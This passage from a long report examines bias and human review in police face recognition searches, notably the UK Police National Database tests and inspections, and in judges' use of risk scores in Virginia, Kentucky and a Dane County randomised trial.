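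A Kentucky case is closer to plain user error. In 2024, police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In his complaint, he says that department policy treated matches only as leads, and he accuses the detective of relying on the match alone. In November 2026, a federal judge let the suit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge was deciding only whether to dismiss the case, so the accusation against the detective remains unproved. The ruling also leaves open whether a witness who has been shown the matched photo counts as corroboration.

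These cases show that human review can fail, but not how often. Between October 2011 and April 2017, New York police recorded 3,817 possible matches, 2,878 arrests and only five misidentifications. Five is almost certainly too low, because it includes only the errors that somebody discovered, and an innocent person without an alibi may never be able to prove the mistake. The lawsuits have the same bias, since they come from people who could show the police were wrong. To compare error rates by race, an auditor would need records of every search, including unsuccessful ones. Many American agencies have not kept such records, although British testers and inspectors have examined searches of the UK's national police database.

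### Amazon's policy on police use

In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition. It extended the pause in May 2021 without giving a reason or an end date, according to the Associated Press's *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*. According to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*, a former employee has since alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to UK police anyway, which the company denies.

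The AWS service terms, updated in May 2026, still include the moratorium. It bars police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. The terms also contain rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which suggests that some agencies other than police departments may still do so. After the FBI's use of Rekognition came to light in 2024, Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium, according to Computer Weekly.

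Under those rules, a trained person must examine the evidence independently before any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. Agencies must also train their staff and publicly disclose how they use face recognition. The rules do not set a minimum threshold.

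## Facial recognition searches of the UK Police National Database

Outsiders never learned how Washington County's searches turned out. British police use a similar system, and much more about it is public, including a laboratory test, a decision by police chiefs about the threshold and an inspection of what officers did with the results.

The system searches custody photos in the Police National Database, which British forces share. The database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Police call these searches "retrospective" because they start from an existing picture, whereas live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports more than 250,000 searches in 2024. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports 291,341 for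 the year to March 2026.

### How a search works

An investigator starts with a probe image, which is a picture of the person the police want to identify. It may come from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*. The investigator sends it to a trained operator, who runs the search. The software scores each stored photo for similarity to the probe and returns a candidate list with the most similar faces at the top. If the operator thinks one of the faces belongs to the person in the probe image, the investigator receives it as a possible match and decides what to do next, such as looking for other evidence, questioning the person or making an arrest.

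The police can limit the length of the list and set a threshold. The threshold matters most when the suspect is not in the database, because every face on the list is then wrong, and the software will not normally return an empty list without a threshold. All 28 false matches in the ACLU's test of Rekognition were errors of this kind. In a police investigation, such an error endangers a stranger in the database who looks like the suspect.

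### The laboratory test

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the database's software, which is made by Cognitec. It published the laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), that December. The laboratory used photos of 401 people aged 12 to 76, whom the Metropolitan Police had recruited in 2022 from agencies for actors and extras and from its youth cadets. The four kinds of photo were custody-style portraits, phone photos like those officers take in the street, ordinary camera shots and selfies.

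The laboratory built the database by combining a portrait of each person with about 180,000 real custody photos, split equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. It then ran 3,513 searches in which the person's portrait was in the database and 3,914 in which it was not.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, all of which had a true match in the database. The table adds searches with no true match. A false positive is one of these searches that still returns someone above the threshold. The groups are those of the person in the probe image.

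| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches and found more than 90% of the true ones. At 0.8, it found nearly all the true matches, but the false matches fell almost entirely on Asian and Black subjects. The false match rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false matches among Black subjects involved women. Among Asian subjects, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though that difference could be chance. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties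 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

Some of these figures are imprecise. The 0.04% for White subjects probably reflects a single false match in roughly 1,600 searches, so the finding that the Black rate is more than 100 times higher is not a reliable measure of the gap's size. The gap itself is not in doubt, since the laboratory's standard error for Black women implies a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 15%.

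Lowering the threshold makes the bias look smaller if an auditor measures the ratio between false positive rates, but larger if the auditor measures the difference. Between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7, the rate for Black people falls from more than 100 times the rate for White people to about four times, while the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 39. With no threshold, every search returns somebody, so both rates are 100% and the ratio is 1. An auditor who looked only at ratios would therefore prefer lower thresholds, which put more innocent people on lists.

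A strict threshold also affects groups unequally. At 0.9, the software found 98% of true matches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects, and only 83% for Black men. Missed matches spare suspects but harm victims whose cases go unsolved. Finding no false matches at 0.9 also doesn't prove that they never happen. Even if all 3,914 searches had been independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.08%, and they were not independent because the same 401 people appear repeatedly.

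### Good photos and no officers

The laboratory's study is a component audit because it assessed "the algorithmic outcomes only" and did not examine any correction by operators. Staff ran the searches in batches and intervened by hand for only 28 images, for example to mark the eyes when the software could not find them.

The images were also better than many that police have to use. Every face was in focus, with the eyes open and about 200 pixels apart, and the photographers retook blurred phone pictures. In a frame from a CCTV camera high on a shop wall, the eyes may be far fewer pixels apart. The lighting did vary outside the custody-style portraits, and people could wear hats and sunglasses. The National Physical Laboratory warns that image quality can change the scores of both true and false matches, and that police may need to adjust the threshold to account for this.

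The Police National Database also has more than 90 times as many facial records as the test database, so lookalikes are more common. If its make-up follows the pattern of arrests in the early 2020s, it contains about 170,000 photos of Black women and 11 million of White men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. False positives would probably rise for both groups, and perhaps more for White men. The laboratory's figures are good evidence that the software treats groups differently, but they can't be used to predict the size of the gap in live searches.

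### Who ends up on the lists

Who appears on a candidate list depends on both the software and whom the police are searching for. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so a force that searches mainly for young men will mostly put young men on its lists.

To separate the two effects, the laboratory reweighted the searches that had no true match, first to give each group an equal share of probe images and then to follow police arrest figures. The next table shows who came top of the list under the arrest-based weighting. Its first column is calculated from the arrest numbers the laboratory cites.

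| Group | Share of probe images | Share of top candidates, no threshold | Share of top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |

Black women make up 1% of the probe images but 9% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.7, while White men make up 69% of the probe images and 29% of those candidates. Part of this difference arises because the test database had equal numbers from each group, so each White man's image was compared with an unusually large number of non-white faces.

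The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. Its figures support this for the total number of false matches. Out of 10,000 searches without a true match at a threshold of 0.7, about 1,260 would put a Black woman at the top of the results if all groups had equal shares of the probe images. With the same software, the number falls to about 120 if the probe images match the demographic mix of arrests. But the mix does not change the risk to a Black woman in the database when police search for somebody she resembles, because her risk in that search depends on the software and the threshold.

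Police decisions also partly determine the mix of probe images. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) cites figures from South Wales on a related practice, in which an officer photographs someone in the street and searches for the face. In 2025, ethnic minority people were 24% of the people officers chose to check, compared with about 7% of the local population. Population is a crude benchmark, since the people officers meet on patrol are not a random sample of residents. Still, if officers used an algorithm this way, it would put more minority faces on candidate lists even if its error rates were equal across groups.

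### The threshold change of 2024

Police leaders knew about the bias long before the public did. In 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, raised the threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and a month later the council reversed the change.

The police case for the reversal is that a search with no result can leave an investigator without a lead. At 250,000 searches a year, a fall of 42 percentage points means about 105,000 more searches that return nobody, and some of those would have identified a dangerous person. A false candidate does no harm if an officer looks at the photo and rules it out. In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office reported that the police trust their existing training and working methods to protect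 people from the bias. In an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page, a minister similarly described a match as only one piece of intelligence in a wider investigation.

Critics can reply that the police gave up a protection with a measurable effect and relied on one that nobody had measured. They also did this without outside scrutiny. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found out more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called the delay disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

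The disagreement is largely about whether most of the lost results were correct. If they were, the higher threshold let real suspects go unidentified, but if most were false, it mainly saved officers some work and kept the wrong people off the lists.

The laboratory's figures can't settle this, but they do show that its test was a poor guide to live searches. Let m be the share of searches in which the wanted person is in the database. Then, roughly:

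share of searches that return someone = m × (true matches found) + (1 − m) × (false positive rate)

If the higher threshold was 0.9, m must be about 15% for 14% of searches to return someone. Dropping the threshold to 0.7, the lowest in the table, would then raise the share to about 43%, well short of the 56% that police saw. Other pairs of thresholds in the table fit even less well. So if the police figures count what the software returned, live searches must have differed from the test in some important way. The old threshold may have been lower than 0.7, or the larger database may have produced more lookalikes. Either would mean that many of the lost results were false. But if poor images gave true matches low scores, many of the lost results were correct. The police could have found out by checking who the candidates were in a few hundred of the affected searches.

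The critics have the better argument about the process. Human review may well catch most false candidates, but that alone would not remove the gap between groups. Take 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database and 10,000 for White women who are not in it. At a threshold of 0.8, the laboratory's rates imply 990 false lists for Black women and about 10 for White women. If officers wrongly pursue somebody from one false list in 50, they would pursue about 20 people from the first set of searches and 0.2 from the second. Review would have prevented nearly all the harm, but searches for Black women would still cause about 100 times as much of it. To close the gap, officers would have to be far better at spotting errors in Black women's searches than in White women's, and there is no evidence that they are.

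### The inspection

The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to look at whether the bias had affected anyone. In 2025, the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches, according to Biometric Update, and recommended that they check their images against the database before closing any investigation.

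Its report came out on 11 November 2026, and the passages quoted by Bot Mutiny describe failures at several stages. Some users submitted blurred probe images or pictures with several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", or that they had to make further enquiries before acting. Others knew the rule but did too little to corroborate a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

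The police case for the 2024 reversal depended on officers treating every match as a lead, and these findings weaken it. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the practice makes innocent people much more likely to be arrested for crimes in towns they have never been to. Pete Fussey, a professor at the University of Southampton and former police adviser on facial recognition, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of such systems. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said the police remained committed to using it ethically.

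The frequency of the failures is harder to estimate because terms like "some" and "a small number" don't give a rate. But CaraComp reports that 74% of searches in the year to March 2026, or about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. If officers misused only one in 1,000 of those results, there would be more than 200 cases a year.

Forces had also kept custody images that they should have deleted. This affects accuracy as well as privacy, because a false match could expose people to suspicion who should no longer have been in the database.

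Scotland's figures show why the share of searches that return a match should be interpreted cautiously. Police Scotland searched the database with 3,813 probe images in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Its match rate was about 2%, which Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* attributes to poor images. The review found that a "sizeable portion" of the force's custody photos from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for facial searches. Image quality alone seems unlikely to explain the difference between 2% and 74%. The 2% may count only matches that an officer has confirmed, and the 74% every search that returns a list of at least one face, in which case the great majority of those lists lead to no confirmed match.

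### The data regulator's audits

The ICO has carried out its own audits of police forces' compliance with data protection law. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the results, which the ICO published in August 2026, as mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, which covers audits of five forces, reports that forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when running retrospective searches. The ICO wanted senior officers to take responsibility for the technology and staff to be properly trained. It also told forces to keep clear records, take images only from appropriate sources, delete them on time and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

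The better results for live cameras may reflect the attention they get. POST reports that only 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using them as of March 2026, while all 43 run retrospective searches. Live use also seems to have prompted more caution about bias. Essex Police had paused its live deployments over possible accuracy and bias problems before the auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The police chiefs, by contrast, had returned to the lower threshold for retrospective searches.

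### Racial disparity after human review

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of racial disparity after officers review the candidate lists. The laboratory excluded this review from its test. The inspectors saw it fail, but the published findings include no comparison by ethnicity of the people officers then pursued. The data regulator checked how forces govern the technology but did not measure outcomes for the people in the database.

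Existing records may not be enough for an end-to-end audit. For each search, an auditor would need to know which candidates the system returned, which of them the operator passed to the investigator, what the investigator did and whether the match was correct. Police do not always log their use of the system, according to CaraComp, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why.

An experiment could answer part of the question sooner. In the laboratory's 3,914 searches without a true match, every candidate is known to be wrong. Researchers could give those lists to trained operators, mix in some lists that do contain the right person, and count how often the operators choose the wrong person for each group. Operators who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the experiment would probably underestimate their error rates. But it would show whether review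 narrows or widens the gap between groups, without putting any member of the public at risk.

### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

When the laboratory's results came out in December 2025, the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm and that independent testers had found no statistically significant bias in it. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026.

Finding no statistically significant bias is a weak guarantee unless the test is large. The National Physical Laboratory also judged the differences between groups in the old software's false positives too small to be significant at a threshold of 0.85. At that setting, the software still returned a stranger in 1.2% of the searches for Black women and in none of those for White subjects. The sample included only 60 Black women, so the test can easily miss a real difference of that size. Bias also persists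 in very accurate systems. CaraComp cites research on the algorithm that ranked first in March 2025, which found false positives 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. A ratio that large can come from tiny error rates, so the absolute rates matter too.

A new algorithm will still depend on the photos in the database. Biometric Update reports that the Scottish reviewers want Police Scotland to improve the resolution of its custody images before it joins the Home Office's planned new matching system.

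The government announced its plans for a law on 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported. The plans include new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of current and future technologies, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The inspectors found that no comprehensive statutory framework governs facial recognition, which makes it harder for forces to understand the legal basis for their searches and the safeguards they owe the public. The watchdog is unlikely to find out whether the bias leads to wrongful arrests unless forces start recording what happens after each search.

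## Judges' use of risk scores in Virginia and Kentucky

Courts record much of what British police do not. Virginia's sentencing commission has a database of every felony sentence in the state since 1995, including the defendant's risk score if there was one. Researchers can therefore compare a tool's recommendations with the sentences people received.

A criminal risk score ranks defendants by how likely they are to commit a new offence or, before a trial, to miss a court date. Nearly all of these tools are weighted checklists. Developers search old police and court records for facts that correlated with reoffending, such as age or earlier convictions, and assign points to each. Cut-offs turn a new defendant's total into a label such as "low risk". A policy then attaches a recommendation to the label, such as release without bail, which the judge is almost always free to ignore. Stevenson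 and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 American states whose courts used risk scores at sentencing, and at least seven more in which some counties did.

### How the recommendation reaches a Virginia judge

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set out to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from custody, and in July 2002 it introduced a statewide risk score for this purpose. The score covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies who have no violent conviction and for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. It predicts whether they will have another felony conviction within three years. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more earlier spells in custody. The inputs include employment and marital status but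 not race.

A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets. If the total is below the cut-off, they tick a box on the cover page, "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the guideline sentence. Alternative punishment, or diversion, usually means probation, or a shorter jail term for someone who faced prison. The judge can turn the pages to find the exact score, but the worksheets give no probability of reoffending. A judge who goes outside the guidelines has to explain why in writing. The recommendation only adds diversion to the sentences that comply with the guidelines, so a judge who ignores it and orders the usual jail term apparently doesn't have to explain.

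Judges followed 44% of the recommendations to divert and also diverted 16% of the defendants without a recommendation. Prosecutors also influenced these decisions, because about 88% of felony convictions came from guilty pleas and prosecutors had often negotiated the sentence. Only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible were scored, and commission staff said that officials were more likely to skip the scoring when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

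### The comparison at the cut-off

Judges might have diverted the same people without the recommendation, so the 44% figure does not show that it influenced them. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared defendants just below the cut-off with defendants just above it. The two groups differ by a few points on the checklist, but only those below the cut-off are recommended for diversion, so a sharp difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

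This comparison assumes that nobody steers defendants across the cut-off. A prosecutor who knows the cut-off could leave out a few points for a sympathetic defendant, and the people below it would then differ from those above it in more than the tick. Steering should produce an unusual number of scores just below the cut-off or a sudden change there in defendants' characteristics. Stevenson and Doleac found no sudden change in age, sex, race, offence, recent convictions or guideline sentence. Their check for an unusual number of scores is weaker, because the checklist makes some totals common even without steering. Even a sound result holds only near the cut-off, so it can't show how judges treated people with very low or very high scores.

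### Before and after adoption

A tool can influence individual sentences and still leave the total unchanged. To measure the net effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after July 2002. A simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up everything else that changed that year, so they subtracted the change among defendants who were not eligible for a score:

effect = (change among eligible defendants) − (change among ineligible defendants)

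The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published paper compares eligible and ineligible defendants in 64,675 felony cases from the two years on either side of the tool's adoption. The share of eligible defendants sent to jail or prison rose by 1.0 percentage point relative to ineligible defendants (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 2.7), so the tool did not detectably free up prison beds. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for diversion as a warning, although the policy never asked them to punish anyone more harshly. According to the 2019 draft, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

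The share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years did not fall, although shifting custody from low-risk to high-risk people should at least reduce crime. In the 2019 draft, the share rose by about one percentage point, a statistically significant increase. In the appendix, it rose by 0.8 points, which could be chance.

These results depend on the assumption that outcomes for eligible and ineligible defendants would have followed parallel trends without the tool. The assumption would fail if prosecutors had started choosing charges to make people eligible, or if another reform had affected only one group. Stevenson and Doleac found that the two groups had followed similar trends before 2002 and that the number of eligible cases did not jump afterwards. Officials also gained easier access to juvenile records when the tool was introduced, but that change applied to all cases.

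The tool's influence also weakened over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

Virginia designed its separate tool for sex offenders only to allow longer sentences for people with high scores. But after its adoption in 2001, sentences for rape fell by about 24%, because judges shortened sentences for low scorers more than they lengthened them for high scorers. No one could have predicted this drop from the tool's accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protects a judge from blame if the person reoffends, and several judges told them so.

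### Leniency towards young defendants

Stevenson and Doleac attribute the disappointing crime figures partly to judges' leniency towards young defendants. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants tend to get higher scores, which count towards custody. Courts have traditionally been more lenient with young people, on the view that immaturity makes them less culpable and that many will grow out of crime. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, judges diverted those under 23 about six to seven percentage points more often than older ones, whether or not the box recommending diversion was ticked.

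If judges won't jail people for being young, the tool can prevent much less crime through custody. A judge who departs from the score may agree that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend but still think that prison is the wrong punishment. An auditor who counted every departure as human error would be assuming that sentencing has only one purpose.

Because age is part of the score, a 40-year-old with the same total as a 22-year-old must have more points for other things, such as a longer criminal record or being out of work. Some of the leniency toward younger defendants may therefore reflect their shorter records. Matching defendants on the guideline sentence, which takes criminal history into account, removes part of this problem but probably not all of it.

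### Simulated full compliance

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation. The results depend on how they define "followed", since the tick allows either no custody or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison. The table gives changes in the incarceration rate, in percentage points, for two versions of the simulation.

| Group | What happened | Every low-risk defendant avoids custody | Low-risk defendants facing prison get 12 months in jail, and the rest avoid custody |
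|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible defendants | +1.0 (could be chance) | −19.3 | −7.3 |
| Under 23, relative to older defendants | about +4 | +12.1 | +7.6 |
| Black, relative to white defendants | no clear change | +3.4 (borderline) | −0.2 |

Full compliance by judges would have achieved the cut in custody that Virginia wanted, but it would also have widened the gap in incarceration rates between younger and older defendants. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, in its published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), treats less incarceration as a benefit and heavier sentences for the young as a harm. In the first simulation, young defendants are worse off only relative to older ones. Given that about 27% of eligible defendants were under 23, the figures imply that their incarceration rate would have fallen by roughly 10 percentage points, compared with 22 for older defendants.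 The 2019 draft gives a wider gap of 15 points because it also removes judges' discretion over people above the cut-off.

A simulation holds everyone else's behaviour constant, but if every ticked box guaranteed probation, prosecutors might bargain harder or bring charges that made a defendant ineligible.

### Race and overrides at equal scores

In Virginia, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to this gap. Stevenson and Doleac detected no statewide change in racial disparities in sentencing, although they couldn't rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so a tool that also disadvantaged them did not necessarily widen the disparity.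 A component audit would have found the gap in risk ratings and might have led people to expect wider disparities in sentencing.

Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the tick, the racial gap did grow, with Black defendants' sentences rising by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag. Judges who respond more to a score may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the result doesn't show that heavier use would have the same effect elsewhere.

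An auditor can test whether judges treat groups differently by comparing defendants with equal scores. In Virginia, Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than white defendants with the same score, after adjustment for age, sex, marriage and employment. Also matching defendants on the guideline sentence reduced the gap to 15%. In a revised abstract on the AI Incident Database's page *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac report that judges followed lenient recommendations more often for white defendants than for Black ones.

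This comparison assumes that people with equal scores are alike in everything that should affect the decision, but a judge might know that one defendant has a place in a treatment programme, or that another has threatened a witness. Stevenson and Doleac tested part of this objection by building their own risk prediction, which used race and a much fuller criminal history. Adding this prediction to the comparison hardly changed the racial gap, so differences in recorded risk do not seem to explain it. The test can't account for facts that were never recorded.

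The score also predicts reoffending weakly, so such facts could add information. Given a randomly chosen person who reoffended and another who did not, Virginia's tool gives the reoffender the higher score 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stevenson and Doleac's more elaborate model reached only 59.1%.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky used its scores earlier in the process, when a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay money bail to leave jail before trial. The state has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the score and recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

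Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported in a brief for policymakers that the release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always complied. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found that the effects eroded over time as judges returned to their earlier habits.

The law changed two things at once, because it made judges look at the score and also told them what to do with it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two. A plain comparison at the line between moderate and high risk would not work, since other relevant factors also changed there. Those factors had been present before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier jump from the later one:

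effect of the law near the line = (jump after June 2011) − (jump before June 2011)

This removes the effect of other factors only if they stayed the same, and one changed because some judges had ignored the scores until the law required them to look. To estimate how often judges had already used the labels, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The estimate was about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone had increased decisions without money bail by 30–40% among borderline cases.

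Another check used people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from these people's low scores, yet the share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation, which resembles the one from Virginia, is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if something goes wrong.

These effects on bail orders are larger than the four-point increase in releases. Some people who avoided money bail because of the law would probably have paid it and been released anyway. An audit that measured only bail orders would have overstated how much changed for defendants.

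### Differences between judges and within one judge's decisions

In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) examined how Kentucky judges responded to the 2011 law. In later slides, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

A gap like this can arise even if no judge treats the races differently. Suppose two judges hear only defendants with a lenient recommendation. The first hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants and follows the recommendation in 80% of cases for both groups. The second hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants and follows it in 40% of cases for both. Together they follow it for 72% of white defendants and 48% of Black ones. An auditor who pooled the cases would find a gap of 24 points, which would disappear if the auditor compared defendants before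 the same judge.

Stevenson and Doleac, summarising earlier work by Stevenson and by Albright, attribute the growth in racial disparity after Kentucky's law largely to regional variation in how much judges used the tool. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary instead attributes it to judges ignoring lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Both can contribute, but the summary omits regional variation, which seems to be the larger cause.

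In Virginia, most of the 15% gap in sentence length at equal risk scores and guideline sentences arose within individual judges' decisions. When Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants before the same judge, the gap fell only to 12%, so differences between judges accounted for about a fifth of it.

The remedy depends on the source of the gap. If some courts follow the tool and others ignore it, the state can use training or firmer rules to make adoption more even. Wider adoption may not help if the same judge follows the tool for one group and not for another. Both kinds of gap have the same consequence for a defendant in jail, so an end-to-end audit should report the pooled figure as well as the comparison within judges.

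### The quality of overrides

Judges can reply that the ability to override a score is the reason for having a judge. They see the defendant and hear the lawyers, so they may know something that no checklist includes. If they do, their overrides should improve decisions.

This is hard to test because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed court or committed a crime if released, a problem known as selective labels. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) got around it in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by using the fact that courts assign bail cases to judges almost at random. Their data come from an American city and begin in October 2016, according to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

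Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants with a certain score and a lenient judge releases 95%. If defendants were randomly assigned to the judges, the two groups are alike, so researchers can use the lenient judge's cases to infer how most of the people the strict judge detained would have behaved. They can then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release as the strict judge did. If the judge's own choices led to less misconduct, the overrides improved on the algorithm.

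The method fails if assignment isn't close to random, for example because one judge works the night shift and sees different crimes. It also requires an estimate for the few people whom even lenient judges detain, who may be unusually dangerous.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and showed signs of making more use of relevant private information. A minority of judges therefore seem to override the algorithm because they know more, but an auditor can't assume that a particular override rests on better knowledge.

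The accuracy of judges' overrides is also an incomplete measure of their decisions. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail young people before trial as well as at sentencing, in which case some apparent errors are acts of mercy. Mercy is a weaker defence for bail decisions than for sentences, because the law directs judges setting bail to consider court appearance and public safety, whereas a sentence may also reflect blame. Overrides could also be accurate on average and still favour one race, so measuring their accuracy can't replace comparing outcomes by group.

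Outside pressure can change how judges use a risk score without making them better at it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

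## The randomised trial of a pretrial risk score in Dane County

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly assigned whether the judge saw the risk score, so researchers did not have to infer the score's influence from cut-offs and changes in the law, as they did in Virginia and Kentucky. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions.

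The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges in dozens of American jurisdictions receive soon after an arrest. It uses nine factors, including age and criminal history but not race or sex. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a flag if the risk of violent crime is high. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation. In Dane County, the main choice is between cash bail and a signature bond, a signed promise to return to court.

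A court commissioner, whom most of the research papers call a judge, makes this choice and is free to ignore the recommendation. PBS Wisconsin reported on one hearing in which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date, and the public defender asked for a signature bond. The commissioner thought it was "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond.

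### Design and main results

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and court staff calculated the PSA for each. If the case number was even, the judge and the lawyers on both sides received a printout of the score. Otherwise, nobody at the hearing saw it. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew the pending numbers. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab planned to follow each case for two years. The outcomes were new arrests, new arrests for violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, and racial fairness.

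Several published analyses use only interim data on 1,891 people, about 40% of the trial's cases. The next table shows how often the judge required cash bail in those cases. Its percentages and confidence intervals are simple calculations from the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

| Group | Score hidden | Score shown | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
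| Everyone | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 (−3.5 to 4.3) |
| Women | 20.9% | 16.2% | −4.7 (−12.4 to 2.9) |
| Men | 26.4% | 28.2% | +1.9 (−2.7 to 6.4) |
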